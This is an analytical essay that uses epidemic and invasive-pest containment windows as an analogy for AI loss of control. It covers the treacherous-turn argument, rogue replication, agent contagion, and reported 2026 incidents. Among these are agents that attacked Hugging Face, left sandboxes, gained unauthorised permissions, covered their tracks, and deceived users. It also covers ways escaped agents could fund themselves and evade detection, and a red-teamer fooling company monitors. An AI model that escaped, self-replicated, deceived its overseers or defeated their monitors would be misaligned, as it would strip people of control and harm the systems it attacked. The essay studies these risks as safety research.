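# Containment windows in epidemics and pest invasions as an analogy for AI loss of control

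## The stages of an invasion, the growth of an outbreak, and what could spread in the case of AI

A containment window is the period in which a spreading threat is still small enough for the available response to stop it. When a new disease appears, public health officials can trace and isolate ten patients, but not a hundred thousand. Biosecurity agencies, the government bodies that keep foreign pests and weeds out of a country, face the same problem with beetles that arrive in shipping crates. Some writers on artificial intelligence now apply the idea to AI systems that escape human control and then copy themselves or recruit one another. Others reject the comparison, either because they expect no window at all or because they expect that engineers could simply turn the software off.

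Who is right depends partly on what opens and closes the window in the biological cases. Pest managers have the simplest picture of that.

### The invasion curve

Pest managers plot an invasion as an S-shaped curve, with time on the horizontal axis and the area the pest occupies on the vertical axis. The curve is nearly flat while the pest is rare, rises steeply once the pest breeds and spreads, and levels off when the pest has reached most of the places where it can live. Managers call this the invasion curve and divide it into four stages: prevention, eradication, containment and asset protection. The Victorian Government's *Invasive Plants and Animals Policy Framework* (2010), which guides pest policy in the Australian state of Victoria, sets different tasks for each stage.

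Prevention means keeping the pest out. Officials assess the risk of a species before anyone may import it, and they keep people and plans ready for pests that get through. Eradication means removing every individual from a defined area, including every seed or other part from which the pest could regrow. It begins with an incursion, the arrival of a pest in a place where it was absent. According to *Prepare, Respond, and Recover* (Hester and Bland, 2024), the agency's first job is to find out how far the pest has spread. This is hard because people may have seen it in only a few spots, the first find may be far from where it landed, and nobody may know how it came in or how far it can travel in its new surroundings. So investigators trace backwards to the likely point of entry and forwards to everywhere the pest might have gone from there. Crews search those places and destroy what they find.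 Finally, the agency has to show that searches are finding no pests because none are left.

In containment, managers stop trying to remove the pest and try to hold it within a boundary, or at least slow its spread. Most of the effort goes to the edge of the infested area, where crews destroy outlying colonies and officials restrict the movement of risky goods. Unlike successful eradication, containment has no end date. In asset protection, managers stop trying to control the spread and defend chosen things instead. In the Seychelles, conservationists built rat-proof nesting boxes for a critically endangered parrot after rat control had failed to save it. Hester and Bland also describe an option missing from the four-stage curve, which is to reduce a widespread pest to a tolerable density, usually by releasing one of its natural enemies.

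North America went through the whole sequence with the emerald ash borer, an Asian beetle whose larvae kill ash trees. Prevention failed without anyone noticing, and the beetle had been around Detroit for years before foresters identified it in 2002. Young infestations are easy to miss because the beetle colonises the upper branches of large trees before the trunk. Agencies tried eradication, found the beetle too widespread, and switched to containment. When it appeared outside the containment zone, they targeted the satellite populations, and eventually, as Hester and Bland recount, they settled for biological control. Towns and homeowners are left with asset protection, which means choosing the ash trees worth saving and injecting them with insecticide every few years. The beetle's spread has cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

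IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, interprets the invasion curve as most people do: the further a species has spread, the less likely and more expensive its eradication. Governments often add claims about the return on each dollar spent at each stage. The curve's general shape is hard to dispute, but Fleming, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Invasive species and their impacts on agri-ecosystems*, point out how much it assumes. It plots area, although the number of animals or plants may matter more. It implies that damage rises in proportion to density, which is untrue of wild dogs and sheep, and that protecting assets indefinitely costs less than driving the pest back. The curve suits pests with well-defined ranges and slow fronts. It can mislead for wild dogs or wind-blown seeds, because a farmer who defends one paddock against animals that roam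 across many properties protects very little. Fleming and colleagues even suggest that the best return on an established pest may come from reducing it to a level at which containment is possible again.

For AI, the bigger omission is that the drawing's time axis usually has no units, so the flat stretch at the left could last anywhere from a weekend to a decade.

### How an outbreak grows, and why many never do

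Epidemiologists describe growth with the reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases that one case causes. An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1, but R does not measure how fast this happens. With an R of 2, cases double every five days if each patient takes five days to infect two others, and every year if each takes a year. Responders therefore also care about the doubling time, which is how long it takes the number of cases, infested sites or running copies to double. If R is 3 and the time between infections is still five days, the doubling time is a little over three days.

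R depends on circumstances as well as on the germ. It falls when people stay at home, when health workers isolate patients, and when fewer people are left to infect. Responders can therefore contain an outbreak without finding every infected person, provided they push R below 1 and keep it there.

Ecologists do the same accounting in different terms. A population grows when births and arrivals exceed deaths and departures. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) applies this accounting to AI agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own through software tools. In the simplest version of its model, each agent in a misbehaving population tries to set up more agents in each time interval. An attempt succeeds with probability q, and each success adds κ new agents on average. Over the same interval, a fraction μ of the population disappears because budgets run out, credentials expire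 or defenders shut agents down. The population grows if κq exceeds μ. Since an agent lasts 1/μ intervals on average, it produces an average of κq/μ others in its lifetime, which is equivalent to R.

An R above 1 does not guarantee an outbreak, because R is an average and the first case may infect fewer people than average. Suppose two diseases both have an R of 2. In one, every patient infects exactly two people, so a single case always starts an epidemic. In the other, four patients in five infect nobody and the fifth infects ten, so the chain of infections from a single case dies out about 83 per cent of the time. (The figure solves q = 0.8 + 0.2q¹⁰, where q is now the chance that the chain dies out.) COVID-19 leaned towards the uneven pattern. Pest introductions fail in a similar way when a few insects land and a frost or a bird kills them before anyone notices.

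The more often a disease is introduced, the less likely it is that every introduction dies out. For the disease that spreads unevenly, ten separate introductions all fail only about 16 per cent of the time, and the chance is the same for ten simultaneous cases. A run of failed introductions is therefore weak evidence about whether the next one will fail.

Many animals find mates or fend off predators more easily in larger groups. Below a certain number, such a population declines on average, even without bad luck. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. Crawley and Tanaka show how collaboration could produce one among AI agents. If joint attempts to gain computing power succeed more often when more agents take part, there is a critical population size. Below it, the population loses agents faster than it adds them, and above it the population grows, even if no agent becomes more capable.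 Suppose, with invented figures, that a success adds two agents for every existing one and that a tenth of the population disappears in each interval. Joint attempts then have to succeed more than 5 per cent of the time for the population to grow, which a large group might manage when a small one would not.

The difference affects how reassuring small tests should be. If small groups die out by chance, enough trials will eventually produce one that survives. But if they die out because they are below a threshold, a large group can still grow out of control even after a hundred small trials have ended harmlessly. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and say it does not make precise predictions, so it shows that such a threshold could exist, but not whether any real system has one.

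Most of this early growth goes unseen. The detection delay is the time between a threat's first arrival and its recognition, and a population that survives keeps doubling throughout. The delay has different causes. The ash borer hid in the treetops, while people could spread the virus that causes COVID-19 before they felt ill.

### How long the window lasts

Suppose that responders recognise an outbreak when it has N cases, that the number doubles every T days, and that the response can handle at most C cases. After t days there are N × 2^(t/T) cases. The window closes when that number reaches C, and solving for t gives its length:

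window = T × log₂(C/N)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between N and C. Suppose an outbreak doubles every 3 days and is detected at 10 cases, and responders have capacity for 1,000. It has to grow a hundredfold before it overwhelms the response, which takes 6.6 doublings, or about 20 days. With ten times the staff, beds and laboratories, enough for 10,000 cases, the window would be about 30 days, or 10 days longer.

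Detecting an outbreak earlier is a more efficient way to gain time than adding capacity. Growing at that rate from a single case, the outbreak takes about ten days to reach ten cases and another twenty to reach a thousand. Each day of delay in detection shortens the window by a day. Responders who notice on day 20 find a hundred cases and have ten days left, and those who notice on day 30 have no time left. They would need ten times the capacity to gain as much time as they would by noticing ten days sooner.

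The doubling time has the largest effect, because it multiplies the whole expression. If the number of cases doubled every hour instead of every three days, the same N and C would leave less than seven hours, and multiplying capacity by ten would add three hours and twenty minutes.

The formula leaves a good deal out, and most of the omissions make it too generous:

- N is the true number of cases, while responders know only the ones they have found. If they have found ten out of a hundred, half of the 20 days has already gone.
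- The response starts at full strength on the day of detection. In practice officials need time to confirm what they are seeing and to agree on what to do, and the outbreak uses that time.
- C is a single number. A thousand cases in one city are a different problem from a thousand cases scattered over forty countries.
- No new cases arrive from outside, and the threat does not change in answer to the response.

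The formula can also err in the other direction because it holds T constant. Frightened people often change their behaviour before any official tells them to, which slows the spread.

Pests often do not double at a steady rate. A beetle population that advances at constant speed in all directions covers an area that grows with the square of the time since it arrived. If responders can treat ten times the area, they have more than three times as long to act, counted from the beetle's arrival. Extra capacity therefore helps much more against a slow front of this kind than against a virus. This calculation fails when pests jump long distances, as when somebody drives infested firewood across three states. Software that can use computer networks can make similar jumps, so exponential growth is a more natural first guess for how it spreads, though still only a guess.

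### What loss of control means

For AI, the purpose of acting within a containment window would be to prevent loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by a large international group of researchers, uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The previous year's edition instead referred to "no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes that wording alongside the looser definition in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which requires only that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the older wording and includes cases in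 which people passively cede control, for instance by relying on AI for more and more decisions. The safety report excludes those cases from its discussion of loss of control, and they have little in common with an outbreak.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its response plan on the distinction between cases where recovery is "extremely costly" and cases where it is "impossible". Governments need ways to halt the systems and then remove them in the first case, but only measures taken beforehand can help in the second. On this definition, if an AI agent gets onto the internet and its operators shut it down within the hour, the incident corresponds to an incursion rather than a loss of control. Loss of control comes later on the curve, at about the point where the containment window closes.

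Experts dispute whether any AI system could get that far. In February 2026 the safety report found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control, and it noted that experts disagree widely about how likely that is. Events the following summer advanced the discussion but did not settle it. In October, Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) listed breaking out of a test environment and breaking into other people's systems as things AI agents had already done, but still classed full escape as hypothetical.

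### Copies, hired agents and bad ideas

People who argue about whether escaped AI could spread are not always picturing the same thing. At least three different things could multiply.

One thing that could spread is the model itself. Training an AI model produces its weights, a very large file of numbers, and anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model. In autonomous replication, an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. Agents could also break into computers and install an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the feared result as a self-sustaining population that outlives the task it was deployed for and that no single party has the authority to shut down. Crawley and Tanaka count only running systems that can help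 to add others, so a stored file does not add to their count. This is the right way to measure growth, but a count of zero would not show that the outbreak is over, because a stored file could still be run. Weed managers face a similar problem with Scotch broom, whose seeds can lie in the ground for 20 years or more and still sprout, so they keep searching long after the last visible plant has gone.

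Agents can also multiply without copying a model's weights. AI companies rent out their models over the internet and recognise customers by an access key, in effect a long password. An agent that steals such keys can start more agents on the company's own computers. This spreads unauthorised use of the model rather than the model itself, and the company can end that use by cancelling the keys once it notices.

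The third possibility is agent contagion, in which an unsafe strategy passes from one agent to another through messages or shared files, without anyone copying a model. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team at the Chinese company Tencent, describes this as an epidemic. One agent finds a forbidden shortcut during an ordinary task. Other agents, which would rarely have thought of it themselves, read about it and use it too, and some of them pass it on. Some also recognise the mistake and stop, which corresponds to recovery. The agents' weights stay the same, and the analogy doesn't require the agents to change permanently or become immune afterwards.

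The closest thing to a real case of contagion among AI agents came in July 2026, when agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board and about 700 that joined the attack. Wu and colleagues caution that the agents may have found the board independently or through something in their common instructions, rather than through contagion. The researchers' own experiments test separate links in the chain of transmission, and they do not claim to have shown a self-sustaining outbreak.

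Of the three, agent contagion most resembles a pathogen. It needs existing hosts, it spreads by contact, and its hosts vary in resistance and can recover. R applies almost directly, as the number of further agents that one affected agent wins over, and cutting the lines of communication serves as quarantine. Copies of weights are more like a pest. Each copy is complete in itself and occupies territory, in this case computing hardware, and eradication means finding every copy, including dormant ones. Agents running on stolen keys don't closely resemble either, because they depend on a single company that can cut them off within hours.

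### Judging the analogy

Resemblances like these are easy to find, and philosophers of science have worked out ways to tell which ones are useful. Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963) sorts the features of two things being compared into three groups. The positive analogy consists of the features they are known to share, the negative analogy of those in which they are known to differ, and the neutral analogy of those not yet known to belong to either group. Hesse compared gas molecules to billiard balls. Both move and collide, but only the balls have a colour. The neutral features were the valuable ones because they gave physicists something to test.

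In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), Paul Bartha argues that shared features, however many, support an analogy only if they produce the result in the familiar case and no known difference would prevent them from producing it in the new one.

Epidemics and pest invasions can be contained only for a limited time because they multiply from a small start, slowly enough for people to notice and act but faster than the response can grow. Programs can also multiply, which is a relevant similarity. A provider's ability to cancel an access key is a relevant difference, at least for agents that depend on one, while the protein coat that viruses have and programs lack doesn't matter here. We don't yet know how quickly an AI system copying itself in the wild would double, how long it would go unnoticed, or whether it would work against the people trying to remove it. These questions belong to the neutral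 analogy, and most of the disagreement is about them.

Those who accept the outbreak comparison want action while the numbers are small, because they expect a point of no return. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) places that point after AI systems achieve reliable autonomous replication. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, describes an escaped system that spreads across hardware where nobody can unplug it. Nick Bostrom, and later Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, expect no warning in time to act, because a sufficiently capable system would behave well until resistance had become pointless. Others hold that software runs on machines with owners who can secure them and switch them off. The computer scientist Vishal Misra, whom Gulf News also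 quotes, attributes the incidents of summer 2026 to "extremely lax" security around the test environments. Gruetzemacher argues for spending now on resilience, including power, food and medicine supplies that could withstand an emergency shutdown, and physical controls that an AI system could not get around.

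## The case for treating escaped AI like an early outbreak

An escaped AI system would need a computer to run on, and somebody would have to pay for it. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie bases the case for early action on that cost in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024). Segerie supposes that a graphics processor, a chip that runs AI models, rents for $1 an hour. An agent that can earn that much continuously and without help can keep itself running. If it earns more, it can pay for copies that also earn money, and the number of copies grows roughly exponentially.

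The population's doubling time depends on each agent's profit margin. Suppose an agent costs $1 an hour to run and a new copy costs $100 to set up (an invented figure). If the agent earns $1.10 an hour, it needs 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to pay for a copy. At $2 an hour it needs about four days, and at 95 cents it can't cover its running costs. A small gain in earning power could therefore turn a population that dies out into one that grows, which fits Segerie's expectation that the change could be sudden. The most capable models need far more than one processor per copy, which raises the costs and, as sceptics stress, limits where they could run.

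Copying takes ordinary steps. The agent opens an account with a cloud provider (a company that rents out computers over the internet), pays for a machine, installs the weights and starts again from there. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had drawn up about a dozen tasks that indicate this capability. According to Segerie, GPT-4 with some simple added software completed a few of them, though not reliably.

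An agent might also avoid paying for the machines it runs on. Aguirre, who fears a system that nobody can unplug, told Gulf News that an agent could use machines without the knowledge of whoever pays for them, break into more hardware, or get money such as Bitcoin.

METR developed the idea in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), which describes AI agents that obtain money and machines, copy themselves, and spread across computers with many owners in many countries. The paper argues that authorities would find it impractical to shut down clusters of computers that the agents had hidden. Its authors disagreed about how large the population of agents could become, and METR decided to give the threat lower priority.

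### Why removal gets harder

Suppose investigators have a 99 per cent chance of finding any given copy, and each search succeeds or fails independently. They find all of ten copies about 90 per cent of the time and all of a hundred about 37 per cent of the time. With a thousand copies, their chance of finding them all is roughly one in 23,000. Containment also becomes less likely as copies spread to more countries. If the copies are in thirty countries, and each government independently has a 95 per cent chance of acting in time, all thirty do so only about one time in five.

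Segerie argues that one surviving copy is enough for the system to spread again. Restarting every machine at a large cloud provider would not end the outbreak, because an agent could lie dormant on a personal computer, or a person could download the model and relaunch it. Shutting down the internet would stop food deliveries to cities. These measures become more disruptive and less likely to work as the copies spread.

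The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because copies of the same program are not independent. Once investigators know how one copy behaves and where its money goes, they can look for the same traces elsewhere, and a larger population leaves more traces. Providers could also scan for the weights themselves, since identical files have identical digital fingerprints, although Segerie notes that an agent could change its fingerprint by retraining itself slightly. Not every surviving copy would start a new outbreak. If agents need many partners to obtain computing power, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model, a few survivors might die out on their own.

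A bigger problem for the outbreak comparison is that, if Segerie is right, there may be no early stage in which to act. If a developer publishes a model's weights, or somebody leaks them, people can download and share the file before any agent misbehaves. Responders might still stop every running copy, but they could not recall the file, so eradication in the strict sense is impossible from the first day. Eradication is more plausible if the weights have reached only a few outside machines.

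Segerie does allow for a different kind of containment window. He thinks the first self-replicating agents would probably be "very dumb", and that people could stop them if they caused enough disruption, though he doubts that society would respond more competently than it did to COVID-19. He places the point of no return at agents that can also adapt, hide and resist shutdown, and gives a 60 per cent chance that such agents would set off an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control. He reasons that copies that avoid deletion remain to be copied, so self-preservation becomes more common by natural selection, even if nobody intended it.

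He expects the number of copies to level off, leaving something like an endemic virus. In 2024 he guessed that such a system was anywhere from six months to five years away. The six months have passed without a known case, and the five years run into 2029.

### METR's work since 2024

METR has since judged the risk from particular models to be low. After testing GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it concluded that incremental improvements on similar models were unlikely to pose a danger through rogue replication. It reached the same view of a later coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it estimated could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR also assumed that progress would stay on trend, so its conclusion does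 not automatically apply to the stronger models involved in the incidents of summer 2026.

METR has shifted much of its attention to what agents do inside AI companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026) describes METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, for which four large developers supplied their best internal models and non-public information. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some left their sandboxes, some gained unauthorised permissions, and some tried to cover their tracks. This behaviour could help an agent escape or stay hidden, but it falls well short of agents sustaining a population on their own.

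By September 2026 the subject had reached a United States Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had actually done (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

### Amodei's warning about a swarm

That same month, Dario Amodei, the head of Claude developer Anthropic, gave a much shorter timescale in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He starts from the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He worries that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could, within six to twelve months, take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under common control.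 He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to grow if AI becomes more powerful without guardrails.

Amodei was describing what a swarm of AI agents might be capable of between March and September 2027, but news reports tended to present this as a forecast of a takeover. For the disaster to happen, such a swarm would also have to exist, share the earlier agents' misalignment and escape.

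Security specialists disagreed about whether AI agents could take over the internet. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, notes that Amodei gave few specifics, and that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were running without their usual safety classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous behaviour. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify considered a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because its networks and technologies are so varied. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that nobody had shown how it would get from concept to reality. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, however, said that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, and would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. In 2024 a faulty update from a single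 security company had that kind of reach by accident, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world.

The critics have the stronger argument about whether a swarm could hold the entire internet. But the case for early action holds even if a swarm could keep only a small fraction of the world's computers, as long as it returned whenever defenders removed it. The variety of networks is less reassuring against a swarm like that, because a botnet can survive on networks that nobody maintains, and small companies, schools and hospitals can take years to patch their software.

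Amodei's timescale also depends on his belief that AI progress has sped up drastically since about summer 2026, because AI now helps to build its successors. A later METR study offers some support. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a post by a writer who works at OpenAI, quotes the study's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Critics objected that Anthropic had redacted much of the data, and that its spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Even if the rate did double, that would not give a figure of six to twelve months, because progress on well-specified tasks is weak evidence of how long a swarm could stay hidden while people hunted for it.

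### What the view implies for policy

If removal becomes much harder with time, most of the money should go into the early part of the invasion curve. Segerie wants a nonproliferation treaty before anything else, since no later measure could recall a model that people have already downloaded. He says he and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote an op-ed calling for a red line against systems that can replicate fully autonomously. Amodei would slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026), he also wants stronger protection against model theft, which would close one route by which weights could escape.

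For detection, Amodei's plan would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators have started work. He also proposes making such access a legal requirement. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would ask which models took part, whether they colluded, and what in their training led to the behaviour.

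Detection could be much faster. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* (2026) finds that people took at least several days to notice the unwanted behaviour in that summer's incidents, and in some cases weeks or months. Those agents were not multiplying in the wild, but if they had been doubling every four days, a single copy would have become about 16,000 in eight weeks.

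Removal would need preparation too. Cloud providers would have to know whom to call and what they may lawfully switch off, and governments would need agreements covering machines outside their borders. Transformer calls for better shutdown mechanisms for models under test, which is a start. Amodei's three steps (embedded evaluators, coordination among democratic countries and global coordination) are meant to prevent a dangerous swarm and include no method for removing one.

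Acting early also means acting on weak evidence, so some alarms will be false. Suppose halting a group of machines for a day costs $10 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the threat were real. The halt is worth ordering if the chance of a real threat exceeds one in a thousand. Applied strictly, that rule could produce hundreds of false alarms for every true one, and operators would soon ignore them. The threshold would also be much higher for disconnecting a country from the internet, which could itself cost billions. Tolerating false alarms makes most sense for cheap, reversible steps, such as suspending an account.

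A false alarm in November 2026 had little to do with detection. After outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and several large companies, the US Homeland Security Secretary told Fox News that a technology contact suspected superintelligence. He added that he was 98 per cent certain the outages were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) traces them to causes such as a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. For officials to act on a warning system, it would need an agreed way to check such suspicions quickly.

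### The factual claims behind the case

The case for early action depends on several claims that could turn out to be false:

- Escaped agents can gain money and machines faster than they lose them. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News that fears of a takeover would be more realistic if there were evidence that models could replicate themselves on other systems. Replication experiments bear directly on this.
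- Models capable enough to do so will get beyond their developers' control, and enough suitable hardware exists outside the largest data centres to run them.
- The population grows quickly enough to outrun an unprepared response, but slowly enough for a prepared one to catch it.
- People can recognise the threat while it is small.
- Hiding improves at least as fast as searching. If each copy that investigators find makes the rest much easier to find, removal might get easier for a while as the population grows.
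- The survivors of an incomplete removal can start again, and the owners of the machines they run on either do not notice or do not act.

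## The case that no usable warning period would exist

People can act early only if they recognise the threat while it is small. Infectious diseases make this easier because they eventually make people ill. HIV circulated for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981, but its symptoms appeared regardless of how closely anyone was watching. An AI system that understood that people would remove it if they knew its aims could hide those aims until people could no longer remove it.

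The containment window is T × log₂(C/N), where T is the doubling time, C is the most cases responders can handle, and N is the number of cases at detection. For a disease, N depends on biology and on how hard people look. An AI that chooses when to reveal itself also chooses N, and it would choose a number larger than C. The logarithm would then be negative, meaning the window closed before anyone knew about the threat. Adding capacity would help less than it does against a disease, because the AI could respond by waiting longer.

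### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes a scenario in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians, and smarter software then reduces the accidents. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a far more general system and test it in a sandbox, where it behaves better the more intelligent they make it. They release it, and once it is strong enough it strikes "without warning or provocation", which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

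Laid out step by step, the argument runs:

1. An AI system has aims that its makers would remove if they knew about them.
2. While the system is weak, its makers can retrain it or shut it down, and they will if it openly pursues those aims.
3. The system understands this, and cares enough about later results to wait.
4. So while it is weak, it behaves as a well-meaning system would.
5. Its makers judge it by its behaviour, and give it more abilities and more freedom.
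6. Eventually it becomes too strong for anyone to stop, and it can tell when it has reached that point.
7. So its makers get their first clear evidence of its aims when they can no longer act on it.

Steps 4 and 7 follow from the others, so a critic has to reject one of the remaining five.

Step 6 treats two abilities as one. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, distinguishes the power to take things by force from the power to resist being shut down or changed. A system might be able to resist shutdown well before it could take anything by force. People would then see the threat clearly but be unable to remove it, much like pest managers who have given up on eradication.

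Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI that did not mind being shut down might malfunction on purpose to mislead engineers into trusting its successor. Another AI, whose goal was to make the project's sponsor happy, might give helpful answers and earn money until it became clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Even a perfect lie detector would not reveal that plan earlier, because the AI would not yet have thought of it.

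Passing ordinary tests is weak evidence that a system is safe if it could be behaving well on purpose to hide bad aims. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is hiding bad aims, and assumes that a well-meaning system would pass every test. If a deceptive system slips up in half of all test rounds, five clean rounds lower the tester's estimate to about 0.3 per cent. If it never slips up, the estimate stays at 10 per cent however many rounds it passes. Current models fall between these two cases, although they increasingly detect when people are studying them, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

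This also makes the argument hard to refute. Someone who fully accepts it can treat a spotless record as grounds for suspicion, and then no behaviour could reassure them. They would need other evidence, such as a reliable way to read a model's aims from its internal workings.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) depends less on a long deception. As Lawfare recounts, they describe a chess program as "wanting" to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and wins. They argue that training an AI to succeed at difficult tasks therefore trains it to want things, and they expect developers to have little control over what it wants.

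*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides the future into a period before an AI could kill everyone or resist correction, and a period after. Developers can test their safety methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second. A passage from the book's online supplement, quoted in a comment on Boaz Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), compares this to testing whether a colleague can be trusted as dictator by giving him pretend powers over one town. The townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of how he would treat a country. Even if every weaker AI were honest, developers would get only one attempt at the first real test of their methods. Reading the AI's internal states would help only if the developers' theory of those states still held for a much more capable system.

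Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that alerts people, might come first. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another part of the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they doubt that people would make good use of it. They argue that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not fail clumsily, so any visible disaster would come from a weaker AI, and people would draw conclusions about weaker AIs. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might ask for permission to rush the development of a better AI for pandemic defence. Developers would also struggle to diagnose what went wrong. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA could trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line, because its engineers understood every component. AI developers can't yet do that with a model, and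 tend to retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

People may also get used to alarms. *The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's language models was sentient. It argues that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early and others rightly dismiss it, which makes the subject hard to raise again when the technology has caught up. The essayist Gwern adds that a warning shot by definition does no harm, so anyone who wants to can dismiss it as a bug that needs a patch.

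Yudkowsky and Soares cite COVID-19 as a precedent. They expected the pandemic, whatever its origin, to lead to a ban on the riskiest experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but in August 2025 they found such research largely unrestricted. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* examines possible warnings such as AI-caused pandemics and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and also finds it quite plausible that none would produce an adequate response.

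Events in the summer of 2026 are some evidence against this argument. After the attack on Hugging Face, a Senate subcommittee took evidence and the head of Anthropic asked for slower progress. But both responses fell far short of the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, and the agents involved in the attack were the weaker kind whose failures they expect people to misread.

MIRI does not expect a warning period good enough to rely on. If it is right, nearly all the effort belongs in the prevention stage of the invasion curve, which here means not building superintelligence. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* contrasts this with a more gradual approach, in which people wait until the dangerous systems are close enough to understand and then decide what to do. That approach assumes a usable warning period.

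### Spread inside the company

A second argument for pessimism applies even if the AI is neither patient nor especially clever. Biosecurity agencies inspect ports because foreign pests have to come through them. An AI model inside the company that built it doesn't have to pass through a similar checkpoint, because it already runs on the company's computers, where employees start new agents all day. It also doesn't have to earn $1 an hour, as Segerie's escaped agent does, because the company pays its running costs.

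Outsiders would see little of this. Evaluators have mostly published their results when a model goes on sale, but a company can use a model internally for months before then, or never sell it. Public results can therefore miss a trend. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the recent speed-up at Anthropic is clear only when the data include its unreleased models.

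METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, the source of the 44 documented incidents, assessed whether such models had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment" inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

The agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They did much worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a METR researcher drew up 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for defeating Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models could barely tell the effective plans from the ineffective ones. In a separate trial, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make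 as much money as it could. It made nothing in any of four runs, which suggests that an agent that had to support itself financially would struggle.

The agents had a mundane motive for taking computing power. Agents often work with a limited allowance of it, and their training rewards them for appearing to finish the task, so taking more can help them earn that reward. On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or went beyond their instructions. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. Bostrom's argument depends on a system patient enough to give up small gains now for a large one later, and an agent that cheats whenever a task gets hard shows very little of that patience.

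The companies' monitoring varied in quality. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile AI and found that he could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught him almost at once if they had been able to read his notes, and they can read the written reasoning that current models rely on for hard tasks. He estimated that if a misaligned model tried to do anything substantial, Anthropic would catch it within days, or weeks at most.

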